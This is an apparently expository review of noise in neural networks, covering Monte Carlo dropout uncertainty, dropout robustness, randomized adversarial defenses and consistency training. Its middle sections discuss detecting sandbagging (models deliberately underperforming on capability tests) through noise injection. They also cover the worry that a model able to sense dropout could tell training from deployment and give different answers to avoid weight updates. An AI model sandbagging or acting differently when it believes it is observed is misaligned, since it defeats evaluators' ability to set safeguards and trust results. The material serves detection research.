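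The spread from Monte Carlo dropout also doesn't always widen where training data is missing. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted small networks to 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network rose in the gap and beyond the edges of the data, but the spread from Monte Carlo dropout stayed about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole without any increase in its estimated uncertainty.

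Gal and Ghahramani had reported the opposite on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, where the spread grew as the network extrapolated into the future. Their network was much larger, with five hidden layers of 1,024 units compared with two layers of 32. But the growth also depended on the activation function. With ReLU the spread kept increasing, while with tanh, which levels off for large inputs, it stayed bounded. Gal and Ghahramani explain this by the different Gaussian processes that the two functions correspond to. A simpler explanation may be the size of the activations, since dropout noise is proportional to them and in a ReLU network they often grow as the input moves away from the data. If that is the main cause, the spread depends on activation size rather than on a lack of data, so there is no reason for it to grow in a gap between data points.

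Djupskås and colleagues did get wider uncertainty in the gap when they combined several dropout networks trained from different seeds. The networks' predictions were similar where there were data and differed where there were none. Those differences come from retraining, so leaving dropout on in a single trained model can't produce them.

Other objections concern the mathematics. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, point out that the dropout distribution covers only a finite set of models. If training produces two weights a and b and the noise can drop either, the possible models are (a, b), (a, 0), (0, b) and (0, 0), whatever the data. In a test with ten weights, this gave 1,024 curves, none of them the true one, so the true model had probability zero. A curve close to the truth could still predict well, so this is not fatal in itself. The more serious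 objection is that the positions of the 1,024 curves follow from the design of dropout and do not indicate which other weights would fit the data.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a related flaw in the original derivation, which one of them had co-written. The derivation treats training as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is undefined between a distribution concentrated on isolated points and a smooth posterior. They proposed a well-defined replacement that includes the earlier workarounds as special cases, so the training procedure can still be justified, though not by the original derivation.

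The benchmark results in the original paper are weaker support than they appear. On ten regression datasets, Monte Carlo dropout had a better log-likelihood than two specialized Bayesian methods. Log-likelihood is higher when predictions are close to the true values and state the right amount of uncertainty. But Gal and Ghahramani tuned the constant τ on validation data and used drop probabilities of only 0.05 and 0.005. At 0.005, dropout removes no units from a 50-unit layer in 78% of passes. Much of the stated uncertainty must have come from τ, which is the same for every input.

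The drop rate largely sets the width of the spread, and users often choose the rate for other reasons. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses a rate of 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) names this dependence on the rate as the main reason the method's estimates are less well calibrated than those of an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks. The spread can still help rank inputs from safe to doubtful if a check on labeled examples has shown that wrong answers tend to have a larger spread. A standard deviation of 0.1 from Monte Carlo dropout has no fixed meaning without such a check.

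### Damaging image networks

Uncertainty estimates are of little use if the noise ruins the predictions. Researchers had long asked how much damage a network can tolerate. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) tested this on AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012. They damaged one layer at a time and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. The intact network scored 79.1%.

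Setting half the connections into any one of the last three convolutional layers to zero left accuracy at 70.8% or higher. Doing the same to the second layer left it at 60.7%, and to the first layer, 26.9%. Damage to the early layers probably reduces accuracy more because they detect edges and other simple patterns that all the later layers depend on. In nearly every comparison, removing whole units, as dropout does, reduced accuracy more than removing the same share of scattered connections.

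Cheney and colleagues could remove up to 80% of the connections into either of two later layers trained with dropout and lose less than 5% of the network's performance. They attribute this to the dropout training, which is plausible, although these layers are also very wide and might have been redundant anyway. Each damaged network resembles a network with a single dropout mask held fixed for the whole test, without the rescaling. The experiments therefore measure how much a typical mask lowers accuracy, but not how often an individual answer changes from one mask to the next.

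### Dropout in 19 language models

Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran the broadest of these tests on language models in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*. They tested 19 transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The models had roughly 4 million to 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers trained each model further on 800 true-or-false items and tested it on another 200.

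Half the items came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model saw a question, the start of the passage and an answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct or belonged to a different question. Caiado and Hahsler call this the memory task, though a model could often solve it by noticing that the answer didn't fit the question. The other half came from HellaSwag, and they call it the reasoning task. Here the model had to judge whether a continuation of an everyday scene was the real one.

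A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The study varied the drop probability in each part and ran 100 passes per setting. For every pass the researchers calculated the accuracy on all 200 items, and they report the mean and standard deviation of those 100 accuracies. Averaged over the 19 models, the results were:

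| Drop probability (attention / feed-forward) | "Memory" accuracy | "Reasoning" accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 / 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Ten of the 19 models were more accurate with dropout off than at the mild 0.1 setting. A RoBERTa model that its developers had already specialized for SQuAD lost the most accuracy, falling from 73.5% to 49.7%. ALBERT fell from 64.0% to 48.9% and the base version of DeBERTa from 80.0% to 70.0%. A small DeBERTa was the most accurate model at the mild setting, with 79.6%.

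Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout damages memory and largely spares reasoning. They suggest that facts depend on precise activations while reasoning has many redundant pathways. The table can't support this conclusion, because the models averaged 50.8% on the reasoning items before any noise was added. Guessing gets 50% on a balanced true-or-false task, so their average had little room to fall. Under heavy dropout the memory score also fell close to 50%, so the models were near guessing on both tasks. A fair test would include only models that could do the reasoning task without dropout. The small DeBERTa, which got 66.9% of those items right at the mild setting, would be a candidate.

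The paper also describes the 53% of models that did better without dropout as suffering "severe" losses. Only five of them lost 4.4 points or more, and three lost 10 or more. With 200 test items, the standard error of an accuracy near 73.5% is about 3 points. Comparing settings on the same items reduces that error, but the smallest differences may still be due to chance in the choice of test items, while the 24-point drop is far too large for that.

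### Single passes and perfect stability

Monte Carlo dropout averages the outputs of the passes before making a prediction, whereas Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately and then averaged the scores, which can give a very different result. If 70% of the dropout masks give the right answer to a question, single-pass scoring counts that question as 0.7, while a majority vote over 100 passes would almost always get it right. They also didn't check whether the spread was larger on wrong answers, although an uncertainty estimate is meant to flag likely errors. Their conclusion that Monte Carlo dropout is unsuitable for uncertainty estimates in these models therefore goes beyond what they measured.

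Averaging over passes would probably not have restored the accuracy of the models that collapsed. If a model guessed at random on each of 200 items, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points between passes. The specialized RoBERTa had 3.1 and ALBERT 3.4, so many of their answers varied with the dropout masks almost like coin flips. The small DeBERTa, which still worked, had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the masks affected each item independently, this implies that about 10% of its answers switched between right and wrong from one pass to the next.

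At the other extreme, GPT-Neo-125M had a standard deviation of zero. Caiado and Hahsler treat such results as high stability, and they rightly include accuracy in their definition of robustness. A model that always answers "true" is just as stable, and models that have learned little from 800 examples may well come close to doing that. The smaller models may therefore be "perfectly stable" partly because they give nearly the same answer to every question.

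Some of the published numbers don't fit together:

- The abstract puts the loss on the memory task at 27 points, the results section at 25.9 and the conclusion at 8.7. The first two figures use different starting points (dropout off and mild dropout), but the third matches nothing in the table.
- ALBERT's accuracy varied by 1.3 points between passes with dropout supposedly off, when it should not have varied at all. Some dropout may have stayed on.
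- For the small DeBERTa, the standard deviations on the two halves of the test are 1.4 and 5.3 points. The overall figure would then have to be at least 1.9, however the two were correlated, but the paper gives 1.6.

The averages raise a larger doubt. Going from no dropout to the mild setting lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points per model, or about 27 points over all 19. The five models with the largest drops lost 59.5 points in total, so the others must have gained about 33 between them. At most nine models gained anything, so those models gained more than 3 points each on average. Random noise rarely improves single passes of a network by that much. One possible explanation is that the weights differed between settings. The paper describes one round of training per model but does not give the drop rate used in that round, and the authors set the rates before loading each model. If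 they trained a separate copy for each setting, the fall to 49.7% could be a failed training run rather than an effect of noise in a finished model.

The advice to avoid Monte Carlo dropout in specialized models has little support for the same reason. It relies mainly on the one specialized RoBERTa model. ALBERT, which had the second-largest loss, is a general-purpose model, and the ordinary RoBERTa had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, again close to what coin-flipping would produce. A safer reading is that a drop rate of 0.6 severely hurts small transformers' performance on the one task they could do, and that a rate of 0.1 did little harm to most of them.

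### Models that never trained with dropout

Most of the models in that study come from a time when language models were routinely trained with dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) notes that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, while no dropout is reported for more recent open models such as LLaMA. Dropout is used to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network sees the same examples many times and memorizes their accidental details. A large language model sees most of its training text only once, so it needs dropout less.

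Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps under those conditions. They trained BERT and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) with and without dropout. The models trained without it predicted text better. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training was worse than not using it at all.

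Monte Carlo dropout loses its theoretical basis if the network was trained without dropout, because Gal and Ghahramani's argument depends on what training with dropout minimizes. The user also has to choose a drop rate, since training did not set one, and the spread of the predictions then measures how the network responds to a kind of noise that was absent from training.

A network trained without dropout may also be more fragile when dropout is applied later. Liu and colleagues found that one method of editing facts worked better on BERT models trained without dropout, and they suggest that training with dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If they are right, a model without those copies would lose more facts when dropout removes random units. The evidence is indirect, and a second editing method showed no difference. However, Caiado and Hahsler speculate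 that models above a billion parameters have enough redundant circuits to resist dropout, and some large models do still answer easy questions with dropout inserted.

If a model's configuration sets the drop probability to 0, putting the dropout layers back into training mode has no effect, because each layer keeps every activation and divides by 1. All 100 passes will agree apart from rounding, and a careless user could mistake this agreement for certainty.

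## What is noise added to a trained model good for, and does the model notice it?

Monte Carlo dropout adds noise to a trained model to measure its uncertainty. Researchers have also used noise to protect models from attackers, who have more trouble fooling a system that behaves a little differently every time. They have also used it to find out whether a model is performing worse on a test than it could.

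### Attacking a model that keeps changing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a model get it wrong. For an image classifier, the attacker usually computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The standard version of this attack is called projected gradient descent.

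Randomness interferes with the attack because the gradient depends on the noise realization ξ. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed randomly resizing and padding each image before classification. Here x is the original image, and ξ includes the random size and position. The strongest attack tested in that paper used a small fixed set of resizing patterns and reduced one network's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) broke the defense by averaging the gradient over random draws. The 2017 paper had dismissed this kind of attack, over many more patterns, as computationally impossible.

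Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain why averaging works. A randomized network normally bases its prediction on the average output of several draws. The attacker computes an alteration δ from one set of draws, and the network classifies the altered image with another. For a linear classifier, the attack fails if

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha}$$

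Here m is the lead of the correct class over its rival, g is the gradient of that lead in the draws used for classification, and α is the angle between the attacker's direction and the most damaging direction. If α is 90 degrees or more, the attack fails no matter how large the alteration is.

Averaging over more draws of the noise gives the attacker a better estimate of the average gradient's direction. Suppose the random part of a single gradient is three times as long as the average gradient. With many pixels, the two are nearly at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between the attacker's estimate and the average gradient is about 1/√(1 + 9/S) for S draws, which is 0.32 for one draw, 0.73 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred.

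However, more draws at classification time don't make the network easier or harder to attack. They bring g closer to the average direction, which reduces α, but they also shorten g because the random parts cancel. In the linear case, the two effects offset each other on average.

### Why tolerance weakens the defense

Attackers often don't need to average over several random draws at each step, because an attack made of many small steps already averages over the noise. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier attacks on five randomized defenses with a single draw per step. The attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, usually with far fewer gradient computations. Defeating random resizing took 200 computations instead of 30,000. Another of the five defenses, stochastic activation pruning, randomly removes activations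 inside the network, much like dropout, and 500 ordinary steps defeated it completely.

Stronger noise obstructs attackers, but it also ruins ordinary predictions unless engineers retrain the model to cope with it. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection, because if the model gives the same answer for every value of the noise ξ, attacking it is no different with the noise on or off.

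They illustrate the conflict with a classifier that has to tell two groups of numbers apart. One group follows a bell curve centered on 1 and the other a bell curve centered on −1, both with standard deviation 1. The best rule without noise is to look at the sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1, and retraining moves the cutoff from 0 to 1 to compensate. With a standard deviation of 1 for the noise, and an attacker who can move each number by 0.5, their formulas give:

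| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, old cutoff | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained cutoff | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority of many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which falls as the classifier becomes more tolerant, and they prove that it always falls in this setting. But the middle column shows that the noise never increases the number of correct answers under attack. It only removes some of the fragile correct answers before the attack, so a larger share of the rest survives.

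The same conflict appeared with photographs. On a ten-class image benchmark, Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transformations to each picture and took the majority vote of 500 predictions. Retraining on transformed pictures raised accuracy on unattacked pictures above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly every time. With high levels of Gaussian noise, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label were almost impossible before retraining and much easier afterwards.

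Random defenses still have some uses. An attacker who can send only a few queries may not be able to average out the noise. Randomized smoothing, which doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker, classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the results to certify that no alteration below a certain size can change the decision.

### Shaping the noise

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, used noise mainly to move the boundary between classes. They were inspired by the cortex, where cells respond differently each time to the same stimulus. Their main test used a small network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. They recorded how an attack or a blur changed the activations in one layer, then added Gaussian noise that varied most in the same directions. They froze the layers up to that point and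 retrained the later ones on clean pictures.

Against a strong gradient attack, at attack strength 0.10, this structured noise gave 54% accuracy. Noise of the same overall strength gave 37% when its size could differ between activations but had no correlations, and 26% when it was equal in every direction. Elsewhere the paper reports almost the same accuracies at attack strength 0.166, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% it reports at 0.18. On motion-blurred pictures, structured noise gave 64% accuracy, compared with about 30% for unstructured noise or none.

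The blur test involved no attacker, so the improvement there can't come from confusing one. But structured noise had a much smaller advantage against Square, an attack that does not use gradients, so some of its benefit against the other attacks may have come from noisy gradients.

The method also has drawbacks. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Noise modeled on one kind of natural change gave little protection against most others, so an engineer would need to know in advance whether to expect, for example, blur or obstructed views. Noise modeled on one gradient attack did protect against other attacks. Preble and colleagues report similar results for a small vision transformer, but that model is far smaller than current systems.

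### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Developers test models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards each model needs. A model that underperforms on these tests, or "sandbags", could therefore be released with too few safeguards. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding noise to a model to detect sandbagging.

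Random noise normally makes a model worse. But a sandbagging model has to be able to solve the problem and also do something extra to avoid giving the solution. *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, a workshop version of the work, suggests that this extra behavior adds complexity and may be less stable. If so, a moderate amount of noise could disrupt the underperformance before it damages the model's ability, and the score would rise.

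Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of models they had instructed or trained to underperform, and found that performance could improve considerably. Each draw of noise changes the weights slightly, so this is a broader kind of randomness than dropout or sampling. This test for sandbagging requires access to the weights but no knowledge of what a sandbagging answer looks like.

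*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project, reproduced the effect on a small scale. The author told Qwen2.5-1.5B to do badly on 350 school mathematics problems, then added noise at five strengths with ten seeds. Accuracy rose for only some seeds. Sometimes a little noise lowered the score and more of the same noise raised it, so an evaluator who tried one seed at one strength could easily miss the effect.

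The model's most common way of underperforming was to skip the reasoning and guess, and its accuracy was closely related to how often it did so. The noise may have restored performance simply by making the model less likely to follow the instruction to do badly. That is still useful to an evaluator, but it is weak evidence that noise would work on a model that learned during training to make subtle errors.

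Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two when it could also train them.

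The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They considered it promising but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the outcome. Training on a single correct demonstration worked better, restoring full performance in every sandbagging model, but this training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Noise could do the same, and a higher score under noise suggests sandbagging only if harmless models rarely improve.

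### Can language models locate the noise?

Language models can sometimes answer questions about noise added to their activations, which makes a noise test harder to interpret than if the noise only disrupted the model's computation. The most detailed evidence comes from *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit LawZero that tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. According to the models' technical manuals, none had encountered either kind of noise in training.

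The researchers put the same sentence into a prompt twice, labeled A and B. They applied dropout or Gaussian noise to the activations of one copy, in the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, and asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. Once the noise was strong enough, every model answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Most models still reached 90% with sentences of only three tokens. The researchers also ran the test without announcing that a disturbance was coming, and found that the announcement did not explain the result.

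To check whether a model tends to pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers showed each model two sentences on different subjects, disturbed one, and asked an ordinary question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always picked it would have scored 50%. Over a wide range of noise strengths, the models scored above 95%.

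Another possible explanation was that noise lowers the probability a model assigns to a sentence, so the model could identify the disturbed copy by picking the less probable one. The researchers compared the disturbed copy's probability with that of the clean copy, and with the probability it would have had without noise. For most models, neither comparison supported the explanation. When the second copy was the disturbed one, it was usually more probable than it would have been without noise.

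In a harder version, models saw a single sentence and were asked whether anything had disturbed it. Without noise, no model wrongly answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise settings where models could still answer easy questions, most answered "yes" in at least 66% of dropout trials and 95.9% of Gaussian trials. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well. Olmo may have done less well because one stage of fine-tuning had made it more inclined to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer.

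### Is a "yes" evidence of detection?

Earlier experiments used steering vectors, which push activations in a direction associated with a concept such as "trumpets". Some researchers took correct answers about these vectors as a sign of introspection, meaning access to the model's own internal states. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B appeared to detect injected concepts with up to 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections also made it more likely to answer "yes" to control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the strongest case, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the control questions, so the increase was not evidence of detection.

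Fornasiere and colleagues ran similar controls. When they disturbed an English sentence and asked whether it was in French, no model answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time. This control is weak because a model that is very confident in "no" can shift a long way towards "yes" and still answer "no". Their questions with no knowable answer, such as whether an earlier coin flip had landed on heads, are a more sensitive check. They report that answers to those questions reflected each model's usual tendency to say "yes" or "no", and they conclude that a general push towards "yes" does not explain the detection results.

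Asking where the injection is avoids the problem, since a shift towards "yes" doesn't help a model pick the right sentence. Hahami and colleagues found that the same Llama model could identify which of ten sentences contained an injection with up to 88% accuracy, and which of two injections was stronger with up to 83%. It could do this only when the injection was in an early layer.

Even so, finding the disturbed sentence may not require much access to the model's internal states. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to identify the disturbed sentence among nine, using the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in the training of Olmo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time while the model performed at chance. The fully pretrained model reached 89.6%. Before training, when the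 weights were random, the classifier scored 37.2%, compared with 11% by chance.

The layers of a transformer therefore carry traces of a large disturbance forward almost automatically, and the model only has to learn to use them. Rubin and colleagues note that their classifier does not prove that the model uses the same traces. A model that can locate a disturbance may still be unable to explain its reasoning or report its other internal states.

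### Naming the noise

It is harder to explain how a model could identify the type of disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one sentence and asked models whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Only Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8 27B became more accurate on both types as the disturbance grew stronger.

The results are weaker than that description suggests, because Qwen3 32B answered "dropout" almost regardless of what had happened. Between the weakest and strongest settings, its accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.0% on dropout and from 4.4% to 14.5% on Gaussian noise. If both kinds are equally common, overall accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. The synonyms "masking" and "jitter" gave better evidence, since the model had no strong preference between them and correctly identified Gaussian noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced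 the same pattern.

With labeled examples in the prompt, most models learned to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart to some degree, and three exceeded 75% accuracy. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels. This suggests they already associated each label with the right disturbance, although nobody has explained how they came to do so.

### How much dropout the models tolerated

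The questions about animals and other subjects also show how much noise a model can tolerate. For each model, the table gives the highest dropout rate at which it could not locate the dropout and the highest at which it answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly.

| Model | Dropout not located up to | Easy questions answered up to |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
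| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.012 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.36 | 0.86 |

These disturbances are large: dropout at rate p changes an activation h by a random amount with standard deviation |h|√(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.92|h| at p = 0.46 and 2.5|h| at p = 0.86. Each model also had a range of rates at which it could both locate the dropout and answer the questions.

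The test was easy in several ways, though. The dropout affected one short sentence, while the question and the rest of the prompt stayed clean. The researchers also disturbed only the outputs of each layer part. A transformer adds these outputs to a running total that starts with the word itself, so information about the word could bypass the dropout. A model could even have answered without reading the disturbed sentence, by seeing that the clean one was about cities and inferring that the other was about animals.

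The 95% is also an average over many questions, so it does not show how often a single answer would change between draws. The result does not contradict Caiado and Hahsler's finding that a dropout rate of 0.6 reduced small transformers to chance accuracy, because they applied dropout to the whole input and used a harder task.

### If the model can register the noise

If a model's score rises when an evaluator adds noise, the noise may have disrupted sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But if the model can detect the noise, it might also be responding to it as it would to a hint in the prompt. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because a model that recognizes the noise as part of a test might continue to underperform. An evaluator could use noise too weak for the model to locate, but that noise might also be too weak to disrupt sandbagging.

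This is a reason for caution, but it is not known to make the method fail. Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights, where it affects every token, while Fornasiere and colleagues added it to the activations of one sentence and left the rest of the prompt clean for comparison. Fornasiere and colleagues also had their models answer direct questions about the noise, and did not test whether a model would use the same information unprompted to change its behavior.

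Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned about what they call training awareness. A model that recognizes dropout could tell training from deployment, whatever the prompt contained. It would then have a reason to give the expected answer during training, to avoid having its weights changed, and a different answer once deployed. Models may already have other clues. The researchers cite a June 2026 Anthropic report that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment.

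In the researchers' own table, dropout looks like a weak clue at ordinary strengths. At a rate of 0.1, which BERT and GPT-2 used in training, six of the eight models could not locate the dropout even when asked. A model trained without dropout could infer nothing from its absence afterwards. A model trained with dropout might become more sensitive to it, which the researchers name as a key question for future work.

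## Can a model be trained to tolerate its own noise?

Engineers can train a model to vary less under noise, usually by penalizing disagreement between noisy runs on the same input. Because a model can be consistently wrong, the training also needs a way to keep its answers accurate.

### Teaching the children to agree

Bachman and colleagues treated a noisy network as a parent whose child models f(x; ξ) all share its weights θ. Ordinary dropout training minimizes the average loss of the children:

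$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;\xi),\,y\big)$$

Here y is the correct answer, 𝓛 measures how far an output is from it, and the two E's are averages over the training data and over the noise. Bachman and colleagues proposed training the parent on the correct answers without noise, and adding a penalty V when a child's output differs from the parent's:

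$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,V\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x;\xi)\big)$$

(The full version can also penalize disagreement in the layers before the output.)

Both objectives encourage agreement. Suppose the loss is squared error, and two equally likely child models predict 4 and 8 when the right answer is 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. This equals the squared error of their average prediction, (6 − 5)² = 1, plus the variance of the two predictions, 4. Minimizing the expected loss therefore reduces disagreement, but the weight on disagreement is fixed. With a separate penalty, engineers can choose the weight λ. They can also apply the penalty to unlabeled examples, because it doesn't involve y.

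This is the opposite of what engineers want from a conventional ensemble, where they prefer networks that make different mistakes because averaging the outputs partly cancels those mistakes. The aim here is for each child to be usable alone.

Bachman and colleagues tested the agreement penalty on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.08%, compared with 1.05% for dropout, a difference of about three mistakes on 10,000 test images. The noisy children were never trained on the correct labels, so encouraging agreement was enough to match dropout. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layers, the paper shows that the two objectives are mathematically the same.

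The penalty was more useful when labels were scarce. With 100 labeled digits and the rest of the training set unlabeled, dropout alone had an error rate of 22.9%, and adding a penalty for disagreement on the unlabeled digits reduced it to 10.8%. Pre-training the network lowered the two error rates to 13.5% and 5.2%. In this experiment the penalty was the cross-entropy between two child models' outputs, which is lowest when the outputs are both similar and confident. Rewarding confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct worked well here, but caused problems when researchers later tried it on language models.

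### R-Drop: two passes and a penalty

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, combined dropout and an agreement penalty for transformers. At each training step, the software:

1. puts every example into the batch twice, so that each copy gets its own dropout mask;
2. calculates the usual loss for each copy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer;
3. measures how far apart the two output distributions are;
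4. adds the two losses and the weighted penalty, and updates the weights using both passes.

If P₁ and P₂ are the two output distributions, the total is

$$-\ln P_1(y)-\ln P_2(y)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)+\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|P_1)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so R-Drop averages both directions. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and its two passes give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The divergences are 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 and 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311, which average about 0.27 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The table compares this pair with three pairs that agree perfectly, assuming the first option is correct.

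| Outputs of the two passes | Sum of the two losses | Penalty | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1.96 |
| (0.75, 0.25) twice | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (0.5, 0.5) twice | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| (0.1, 0.9) twice | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The penalty alone can't distinguish two passes that agree on the right answer from two that agree on a wrong one or are equally unsure. The accuracy term has to do that, but the penalty can outweigh it. At α = 5, two passes that both guess 50/50 can have a lower total loss than two that both favor the right answer but disagree about how strongly. The danger is smaller with more options, because guessing evenly among 10,000 tokens would add a loss of 9.2 per pass. Still, too much weight on agreement did hurt German-to-English translation. The quality score BLEU rose from 34.64 without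 R-Drop to 36.05 at α = 1 and 37.25 at α = 5, then fell to 36.95 at α = 10.

R-Drop raised the average BLEU score on eight smaller translation tasks from 32.4 to 34.7. It also raised BERT's average on a set of language-understanding tests from 82.9 to 84.1, and the ImageNet accuracy of the larger of two image classifiers from 85.2% to 85.6%. Its English-to-German translation result was the best published at the time. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since large language models usually train without dropout. They also measure accuracy, so they don't show how often a model's answers would change if dropout were left on after training.

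### What the theory guarantees

The theory is strongest for much simpler models. For a linear model followed by a softmax, Liang and colleagues prove that if the average divergence between two dropout passes is at most ε, the loss of the full network differs from the average loss of its noisy versions by at most a constant times √ε. This supports the idea that training the noisy versions to agree makes the full network a better substitute for their average, but the proof does not cover deep networks.

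Jain, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) prove in *To Drop or Not to Drop* that dropout makes training more stable for generalized linear models, which apply one fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs. Stability here means that changing one training example has little effect on the trained model, which is different from the model tolerating its own noise. They also use this stability to protect the privacy of people in the training data.

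One of their results does bear on internal noise. For linear regression with half the inputs dropped, they show that the expected squared error is the ordinary squared error plus the average of

$$\sum_j \theta_j^2 x_j^2$$

where θ_j is the weight on input x_j. This sum is exactly the variance that dropout causes in the output. Training with dropout therefore penalizes the model's sensitivity to dropout, and the model reduces that sensitivity by using smaller weights.

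Smaller weights reduce noise but can make the output less accurate. In the one-weight network from the discussion of Monte Carlo dropout, training produced a weight of 0.9, which gave a standard deviation of 0.30 but left the output wrong by 0.1 with dropout off. A weight of 1 would remove that error and raise the standard deviation only to 0.33.

Jain and colleagues say that their stability guarantees hold only for generalized linear models. When they removed part of the MNIST training data, deeper networks trained with dropout lost less accuracy than those trained without it. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove instead that random dropping can move training away from a poor solution. Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, also study a population of networks produced by random training, but measure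 how those networks respond to altered inputs.

### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

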